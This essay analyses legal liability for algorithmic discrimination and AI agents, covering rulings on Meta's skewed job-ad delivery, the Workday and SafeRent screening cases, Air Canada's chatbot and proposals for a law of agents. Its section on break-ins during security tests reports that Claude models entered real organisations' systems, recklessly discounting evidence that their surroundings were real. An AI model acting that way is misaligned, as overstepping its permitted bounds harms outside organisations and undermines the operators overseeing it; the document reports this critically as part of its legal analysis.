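The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found such a duty on 18 February 2025. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had complained about Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, published by their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that in Global Witness's tests women made up 97% of the audience for receptionist ads and men 96% for mechanic ads. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across several countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% for stereotypically female ones.

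European law made this evidence more useful than it would have been in a US court. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that several EU equality directives define indirect discrimination in similar terms. Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. In a 1989 case about an opaque Danish pay system, the European Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the employer because women couldn't find out why they earned less, and Facebook users are in a similar position.

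The Institute treated showing job ads as a service, so Meta owed users equal treatment in providing it. It accepted that the tests raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also held that Meta had a duty to investigate how far its algorithm produced stereotyping and to counteract that stereotyping, according to a summary by Prakken d'Oliveira. Meta hadn't shown that it had done so.

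Meta conceded that a user's gender could be an input to the algorithm and didn't refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping, according to the ruling, as quoted in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In a US court, the concession might support a claim of intentional discrimination under *Manhart*. The concession also makes "indirect" a slightly odd label, since using someone's sex to treat her differently sounds direct. The label matters because European law generally allows businesses to justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination.

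The ruling establishes Meta's duty more firmly than it establishes the cause of the skew. Global Witness hadn't controlled for differences in qualifications, so Meta might have been able to justify some of the skew, but it needed evidence to do so. The Institute didn't need to decide how uneven an audience can lawfully be.

The Institute said Meta must revise its algorithm, but the Institute's rulings aren't binding. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* misleadingly reported that the Institute had "ordered" the change. Experts told CNN that a court would have to consider the findings if the case went further.

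The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has itself argued against making its rulings binding. It fears that companies would respond by hiring more lawyers and arguing more about procedure, which would hurt people who now bring complaints without a lawyer. This argument makes sense when a tenant complains about a landlord, but less sense when the complaint is against Meta, which can afford plenty of lawyers and has less to fear from a ruling it can ignore.

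### The French decision

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained to it, again relying on Global Witness's test ads. The watchdog found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and called this indirect discrimination.

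The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make their job ads non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to describe what they would do. Meta rejected the decision on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a spokesperson said, as quoted in NDTV's article of the same title.

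That statement gave no reasons. Responding to an earlier complaint in Britain, a Facebook spokesperson had told Global Witness that the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. Showing people relevant ads is a legitimate aim, but under European law the method also has to be appropriate and necessary. Meta would need to explain why it couldn't show relevant ads with less skew, and this is harder to explain after its correction in the United States. Meta has also pointed to its ban on targeting job ads by gender in France, the Netherlands and many other countries. The ban doesn't address a complaint about delivery, since Global Witness hadn't targeted either sex.

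The French decision doesn't bind Meta either. The watchdog can publish a special report if a company ignores its recommendations, and it can give its opinion to a court that hears a related case. The three months ended in early 2026, and neither Meta nor the watchdog appears to have announced a change to the algorithm since then.

The campaigners also complained to the French and Dutch data protection authorities, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. Those authorities can impose fines, so their decisions could matter more to Meta. No decision from either appears to have been reported.

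The Dutch and French decisions suggest that Europe's rules on indirect discrimination suit automated discrimination quite well, although Verfassungsblog (2022), an online forum on constitutional law, had argued after Meta's US settlement that European law was inadequate for it. Enforcement remains weak in Europe, where neither official finding of discrimination is known to have led to a correction. The United States obtained a correction without such a finding.

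### Liability for effects

Supporters of liability for effects argue that a woman who never hears about the warehouse job loses the same chance whether an employer excluded her on purpose or a model optimized for clicks did not show her the ad. In their view, a rule about intent might have been adequate when people made most of these decisions and sometimes revealed their reasons, but it is a poor fit for a system that has no reasons to reveal. Liability for effects also gives companies a reason to look for problems they would otherwise never notice.

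Opponents of disparate-impact liability worry that a business can't know in advance which disparity will lead to a lawsuit or whether a judge will accept its justification. Its safest course may be to keep every group's numbers close together, even if that means treating individuals differently because of their sex or race. Justice Scalia made this objection in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), writing that disparate-impact rules often require employers to consider race when making decisions.

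The objection has some force, but it is weaker for advertising than for hiring. A hiring quota can deny a qualified person a job, whereas showing an ad to an even audience only gives more people the chance to apply, and the employer can still choose the best applicant. Someone who believes the law should guarantee opportunity and not outcomes could still support an even audience, because seeing a job ad is an opportunity.

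The legal test doesn't require equal numbers, since a company may justify a disparity. Opponents can fairly reply that defending a practice in court is expensive even for a company that wins. Clear thresholds for ads, based on large and persistent gaps, would reduce that expense.

### Corrections that use estimated race

*Ricci* also shows that correcting a disparity can itself be unlawful. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was intentional discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

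According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), VRS doesn't use the individual viewer's race when it sets a bid, but if it works, the effect is the same as if it did. Opponents can therefore call it racial balancing by proxy. They can add that Meta adopted VRS to change the audience's racial make-up, whereas nobody intended the original skew. If only intent matters, VRS may be easier to attack in court than the skew it corrects.

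Supporters compare VRS to ordinary outreach, such as an employer advertising in a newspaper with more Black readers. They argue that VRS rejects no applicants and that nobody is entitled to see a particular ad. But defenders of the platform also make the second argument, so supporters can't rely on it too heavily. On a fixed budget, the correction means men see the ad less often. If missing the ad harms women, it also harms the men who would otherwise have seen it. Supporters therefore have to defend the correction as a fairer division of a limited number of views.

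Opponents have a similar problem, because if adjusting bids through browsing habits counts as using race, a click model that skews the audience through the same habits arguably does too. They can distinguish the two by purpose, but then they must accept the original skew simply because nobody intended it.

In 2023 the Dutch Institute considered the case of Breeze, a dating app that suspected its own matching algorithm of disadvantaging dark-skinned users. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, report that the Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. A company can hardly check whether it has prevented such discrimination without some information about users' ethnicity, even if collecting it is uncomfortable.

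A US platform that fears lawsuits from both sides could start with changes that don't refer to race, such as no longer using pictures to predict who will respond to a job ad, or optimising for reach by default. It could then use estimated race only to check whether the audience had become more racially balanced. This fits the preference for race-neutral remedies in *Inclusive Communities*, but it might correct less of the skew than VRS does. The platform would have to decide whether to leave the remaining disparity or use racial estimates to reduce it.

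## Whether the answers hold for hiring software, tenant screening and AI agents

The analysis of the warehouse ad depends on three features of advertising. The platform mostly controls who sees an ad, the employer sees little of the result, and outsiders can test the system with paired ads. Hiring software, tenant screening and AI agents each differ from advertising on at least one of these points, and the difference usually gives the deployer less of an excuse.

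They also differ in what the injured person knows. A rejected applicant knows that she applied and failed, which makes it easier for her to sue than for a woman who never saw the warehouse ad.

### Hiring software

Suppose the warehouse employer uses another company's software to sort the applications it receives. The software vendor designs the model, as the platform did. But the employer has a record of every applicant, can usually see how the software rated each one, and can interview someone with a low rating.

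The employer can also check whether the software favours men. Suppose 90 men and 20 women click on its ad, and all of them apply. The software recommends 36 of the men (40%) and 5 of the women (25%). The women's rate is 62.5% of the men's, well below the four-fifths (80%) threshold in the federal guidelines on hiring tests. With so few women, chance could easily explain the gap, but an employer that hires all year would soon have enough applicants to tell whether it was chance.

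The skew from the software multiplies the skew from the ad. Men saw the ad three times as often, clicked one and a half times as often when they saw it, and got a recommendation 1.6 times as often when they applied:

**Men per woman on the shortlist = 3 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 7.2**

The shortlist is therefore 88% male. Only the last of the three factors is visible in the applicant records. If the software treated men and women alike, the shortlist would still be 82% male, and an employer that had checked only its software might think it had nothing to correct.

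Paired tests are possible in hiring too. Economists were sending employers matched CVs long before anyone audited ad delivery. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 and found that CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An outsider who does this today can't tell whether software or a recruiter rejected a CV, but the vendor can, because it can run the same application through its model twice with one detail changed.

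### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to large employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleged that Workday's screening tools had discriminated against him on all three grounds, and that he had failed to get more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. He sued only Workday, not the employers.

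Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. In July 2024 she rejected his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had argued that an agency has to procure workers for employers.

But Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability cover employers' agents as well as employers. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed over their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage" (quoted in O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*). She contrasted this with software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. She saw no reason to treat software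 decisions differently from human ones, and wrote that doing so could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

Before the ruling, Lin asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor sold employers a service that it knew would screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor is Subject to Title VII*. An employer that didn't know about the screen could say it didn't intend to discriminate. The vendor did intend to, but the statutes wouldn't cover it if it were neither an employer nor an agent. Treating the vendor as an agent brings it under the statutes.

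Mobley's evidence was thin, though adequate for that stage. Some rejections had arrived within an hour of his application or outside business hours, including one at 1:55 in the morning. The timing and number of rejections suggest that software rejected him, but they are weak evidence of why, since a program that rejected everyone without a forklift licence could also send emails at night. Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she let his disparate-impact claims go ahead.

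The agent theory fits Meta less well. An employer that buys a job ad hasn't asked Meta to reject anyone, and the women who never saw the ad never became candidates. A plaintiff could argue that finding applicants is also a traditional function of employers, and that they have delegated it to Meta. That argument is plausible but goes further than Lin did.

If a vendor is the employer's agent, the employer generally remains liable too, as the California real estate agency could be for its salesman. Treating the vendor as an agent is therefore more useful to someone who wants to divide responsibility than to someone who wants to shift it all to the vendor.

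### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on Mobley's age claim, which allowed other applicants to receive notice of the case and join it. She found he had plausibly shown that they were all subject to a common policy with an alleged disparate impact. That July, she included people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore used different algorithms, but she left that issue for later.

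In June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of disability or illness. Workday replied that its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits. That doesn't fully answer the claim, because a gap in a CV can reveal an illness, just as a person's browsing can reveal their sex.

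The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Their request made national news in September, including in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from BIN 1340 in Dayton. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) explains the company's arguments in the two filings.

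Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Whether Workday acted as an agent would therefore have to be decided separately for each job. If Workday's account is true, the company differs in an important way from Meta, which runs one delivery system for every advertiser. An employer should bear more of the responsibility when it has more control over how the software is set up.

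Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. Their declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't, and people reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. The employer counts support Workday's position on who belongs in the collective, since about four fifths of the employers weren't using the features. But the similar outcomes are poor evidence that the features are harmless, because people join a case like this after employers reject or ignore them. Their outcomes would look alike even if the software rejected older applicants twice as often. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age.

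Nobody has produced those rates. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained in the case doesn't include applicants' ages, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday has told the press that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Both statements can be true if Workday tests on other data, but then it should be able to describe those tests.

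Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

### Louis v. SafeRent

Landlords use screening software to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent and keep to the lease. Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a government housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. The building's management company, Metropolitan, rejected her because of her score from a firm called SafeRent. Louis had to take a more expensive flat in an area with more crime.

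Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent in 2022, and Louis also sued Metropolitan. Kelley (2023) summarises their description of the score in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. It runs from 200 to 800 and draws on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. Each landlord chooses the minimum score it will accept, and SafeRent then reports whether to accept or decline the applicant. SafeRent doesn't reveal how much weight it gives each factor, so landlords choose the minimum without knowing the weights, and they can't change them.

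The plaintiffs complained mainly that the test counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored vouchers. If the rent is $2,000 a month, for example, a housing authority would pay $1,380 directly to the landlord under a voucher like Louis's, and the tenant would pay only $620. A test that ignores the authority's share may greatly overestimate the risk that the landlord won't get paid.

They also argued that relying on credit history disadvantages Black and Hispanic renters. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. About 45% of Black consumers had subprime scores, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 18% of White consumers. If its applicants resembled consumers generally, a landlord that rejected everyone with a subprime score would accept 55% of Black applicants, about two thirds of the 82% rate for White applicants.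 SafeRent's score isn't a credit score, so its disparity could be larger or smaller.

SafeRent argued that it shouldn't be liable because landlords made the final decisions, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Judge Angel Kelley rejected this argument at the pleading stage in July 2023. Orrick's *Tenant screening company subject to FHA* (2023) explains that the Fair Housing Act could cover SafeRent even though it wasn't a landlord, because property owners had allegedly relied solely on its decisions and so effectively gave it the authority to make them. The housing claims against Metropolitan also went ahead, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al* notes. Kelley therefore left open the possibility that both the vendor and the deployer were liable for the same rejection.

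### What SafeRent agreed to do

SafeRent settled for up to $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) sets aside $1.175 million for the rejected renters, the cost of running the settlement, and awards of up to $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas. The renters' lawyers could request up to the remaining $1.1 million.

The changes to SafeRent's practices matter more. For five years, SafeRent may not provide a score or a recommendation based on one for applicants with vouchers. Landlords that want a score must certify that the applicant has no current voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). ABC News reports that if SafeRent develops a new score for these applicants, an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it. Under the U.S. District Court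 for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), the court will supervise the settlement for five years after SafeRent confirms it has made the changes.

The certification divides the work sensibly, because the landlord knows who has a voucher and SafeRent may not. Meta's correction for housing ads likewise depends on the advertiser to declare what kind of ad it is. But withdrawing a score is much simpler than correcting it, and it helps only some of the people the score may harm. A Black applicant without a voucher can still lose a flat because of old medical debts, though the plaintiffs' argument about credit history would apply to her too.

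### The same company in another court

A federal appeals court reached a different result in February 2026 in a case against the same company, which was then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move with her disabled son to another flat in her building. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked the son's criminal record using a CoreLogic product called CrimSAFE (Menashi, 2026, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*).

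The court held that CoreLogic wasn't liable under the Fair Housing Act because it hadn't made the housing decision, according to Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. The ruling sets a precedent for federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but not in Massachusetts.

A difference between the two products may reconcile the rulings. Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026) describes CrimSAFE as searching for criminal records that met criteria the landlord had chosen. SafeRent's score was the company's own judgment of an applicant's risk. Lin drew a similar line in the Workday case between applying an employer's criteria and taking part in the decision. A vendor can fairly claim to be a neutral tool if it only searches for what the customer asks for, but not if it decides what should count against an applicant.

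The distinction may not hold in every case. A landlord can always refuse to follow a score, so a court that asks only who made the final decision would not hold SafeRent liable either. Kelley avoided this result by provisionally accepting that landlords relied on the score alone. If SafeRent had gone to trial and shown that landlords often overrode its scores, the case against it would have been weaker and the case against the landlords stronger.

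Section 230 is much less of an obstacle in these cases than in the ad cases. SafeRent and Workday produce their own scores, so a plaintiff doesn't have to separate the vendor's conduct from content that someone else supplied.

### A deployer that sees the score

Louis tried to appeal with references from landlords and an employer, but Metropolitan replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". This sounds like the warehouse employer's excuse that it couldn't control Facebook's auctions, but Metropolitan's excuse is much weaker.

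Metropolitan could have signed a lease whatever SafeRent's software reported. A different company rejected Douglas based on her SafeRent report, but she appealed with help from a housing group and got the flat. If Metropolitan couldn't make an exception, that was because it had decided not to. The warehouse employer doesn't have that choice, because it doesn't know which women Facebook passed over.

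Metropolitan could also have known that Louis had a voucher, which the score left out, and that the housing authority would pay most of her rent. A landlord doesn't need to understand an algorithm to see that the voucher affects whether she can afford the flat.

However, a landlord who sees individual scores may not see enough of them to detect a pattern of discrimination. A landlord with ten flats may reject three Black applicants in a year, which is too few to show whether the score is biased. SafeRent screens applicants for many landlords, so it is better placed to find out. The landlord should therefore have to consider each applicant individually and ask the vendor what testing it has done, while the vendor should do the testing. An employer with thousands of applicants could reasonably be expected to do some testing of its own.

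A person who approves every recommendation in a few seconds adds little protection and may only end up taking the blame. Vendors have an incentive to keep such a person in the process because they can then say that someone else decided. Courts could discourage this by asking how often the deployer departs from the recommendation instead of whether it is free to do so.

### Instructions to an AI agent

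An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses many of those steps itself. The warehouse employer might tell one, "Find me ten good candidates for this job." The agent could then write the ad, pick a photograph, buy space on Facebook, ask for clicks and rank the people who reply.

The argument for holding the employer responsible for a skewed ad relied largely on choices such as the photograph and the objective. An employer that leaves those choices to an agent can say it didn't make them, but it chose to delegate them and could have asked to approve the ad first. It may also be able to read a log of what the agent did, which is more than Facebook provides about its auctions. So the objection that the deployer can't see the result is often weaker for agents, although an employer that uses an agent to save time may not want to read a long log.

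Paired tests should also be easier to run on agents. A tester can give an agent the same pile of CVs many times, changing only a name. One pair isn't enough, because the agent's answers may vary from run to run. If the agent picks a candidate 50% of the time under one name and 40% under another, the tester needs nearly 400 runs with each name for a good chance of detecting the difference. This is still much less work than buying ads for months. The harder problem is that no set of tests will cover everything an agent can do.

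### A refund and some unapproved discounts

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for an AI system that deals with the public concerns a simple chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of the site, didn't allow the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

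In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, after its chatbot misstated a rule to a customer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal said this didn't excuse the airline, since a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another.

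The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is convincing. Air Canada chose the chatbot, put it on its own site and could have corrected or removed it. The tribunal didn't need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake, or whether another company had built it.

A shop that advertises with Meta may have much less control. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a problem that the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen discovered. Meta's tools took discounts from shops' websites and displayed them in the shops' Facebook and Instagram ads. This could happen when a shop copied an old ad, even if it had turned promotions off on the original. A separate setting elsewhere in Meta's system controlled whether Meta could use the offers it found.

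A customer who sees such a discount is in much the same position as Moffatt. The ad carries the shop's name, and the customer can't know which settings the shop chose, so it would be reasonable to make the shop honour the offer. Unlike the chatbot's answer, the discount was real and came from the shop's own website, so the harm may be small.

But the shop has a better complaint against Meta than Air Canada had against anyone, because Meta's tools didn't carry the shop's instruction over to the copy. Meta could have fixed this once for every shop instead of leaving each one to find the second setting. If Meta's current terms make advertisers responsible for changes its AI makes to their ads, the shop may still have to bear the loss. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether that would be fair, because the case was only about fairness to the customer.

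The ruling helps the women who missed the warehouse ad even less. Moffatt could sue for having relied on false information from the chatbot. The women received no message, so their claim would have to rest on a duty of equal treatment rather than a duty to give accurate information.

### Break-ins during security tests

Sometimes the operator's mistake and the AI's behaviour both contribute to the harm. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing an assigned task and had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

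In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed its models as well as the setup. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It called this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A company assessing its own product has reasons to be lenient, so this criticism is more credible than a finding that cleared the models would have been.

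If a manager gives a demolition crew the wrong address, and the crew sees breakfast on the table but knocks the house down anyway, both are at fault. The harm would have been avoided if the manager had given the right address or the crew had stopped to check, so neither can use the other's mistake as a complete excuse.

The warehouse ad is different because the employer made no comparable error. Its instruction was accurate and described the result it wanted. The incidents are more like an employer uploading the wrong customer list and the platform ignoring clear signs of a problem. They also show that a neutral or well-meant instruction can't protect outsiders if the system doesn't detect when the facts have changed.

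Unlike a demolition crew, a model can't pay damages or lose a licence, so any liability for its reckless actions has to fall on a company. Lawyers disagree about which company and on what basis.

### Proposals for a law of agents

Agency law already makes principals answer for those who act for them. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business may also have to keep promises that its agent seemed entitled to make. This doctrine would explain the result in *Moffatt* and would probably require the shop to honour a discount it had not approved.

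However, software isn't an agent in the traditional legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. And an employer is usually liable for an employee's accident only if the employee was at fault, but it is hard to say that a program was at fault. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify the problems: an agent knows things its principal doesn't, and may misuse its discretion. Kolt doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and punishment will work well on software that acts very fast and can't reliably explain its decisions.

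Agency law also doesn't settle who the principal is. The deployer gives the agent its task, but the developer trained it and may be able to change its behaviour overnight. The deployer is the natural choice when the agent breaks a promise to a customer, but the developer makes more sense when the agent acts recklessly whatever its task.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would hold the people and companies behind AI to objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. This avoids the question of what a program intends. A company shouldn't owe less care because it replaced an employee with a program. In the security tests, the issue would be whether a careful human tester would have stopped on seeing the same evidence, and nobody would have to decide whether Claude knew the systems were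 real.

This approach suits discrimination quite well. Under an objective standard, a court could ask whether a reasonable recruiter, told to advertise to all adults, would have shown the ad to three times as many men as women. The recruiter probably would not have, at least without mentioning it. But a human recruiter may be the wrong comparison. A platform can count every viewer, which no recruiter could do, so it should arguably have to meet a higher standard.

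Under strict liability, victims would not have to show that anyone fell short of a standard. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat developing and using advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Victims would then not have to identify the precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible if nobody knows how to make the system safe.

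Strict liability also affects how often companies use a risky system. Suppose an agent earns its operator $5 per task, but even with every reasonable precaution, each task has a one in a thousand chance of costing someone else $10,000. The expected loss is $10 per task. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator doesn't pay for those losses, so it will keep using the agent and cost other people twice what it gains. Strict liability makes the operator pay for them, so it will stop using the agent until the agent is safer.

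That is a strong argument when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, because the victim did nothing to invite the break-in and always suffers a clear loss. It is less persuasive when a job ad reaches a skewed audience, because a difference between the numbers of men and women who see the ad may be due to chance or to a real requirement of the job. A company that had to pay for every disparity would aim for equal numbers everywhere, as opponents of disparate-impact law fear. Strict liability for discrimination would therefore need a rule about which disparities count, and that rule would bring back most of the arguments about justification.

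The proposals can also work together. A deployer might be responsible to customers for its agent's promises, the deployer and the developer might both owe reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the developer might be strictly liable for break-ins. Insurers could cover part of the risk, though a small employer might find the premiums too high if its agent's developer shared no test results.

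The table compares who has the power and the information in each setting.

| Setting | Who sets the objective | Who sees the result | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ad on Facebook | The employer, from options the platform offers | The platform; the employer sees a breakdown by sex but not by race | Mostly the platform; the employer can change its bid, pictures and objective |
| Hiring software | The vendor designs the rating; the employer sets the job's requirements | The employer, for its own applicants | The vendor can change the model; the employer can overrule it or switch it off |
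| Tenant screening score | The vendor designs the score; the landlord picks the minimum | The landlord, for its own applicants; the vendor, for the scores it issues to all landlords | The vendor can change the score; the landlord can lower the minimum or ignore it |
| Customer-service chatbot | The company that puts it on its website | The customer, and the company if it reads the conversations | The company can correct or remove it |
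| AI agent with an open-ended task | The deployer in general terms; the agent fills in the details | The deployer, if it keeps and reads a log | The deployer can limit or stop the agent; the developer can retrain it |
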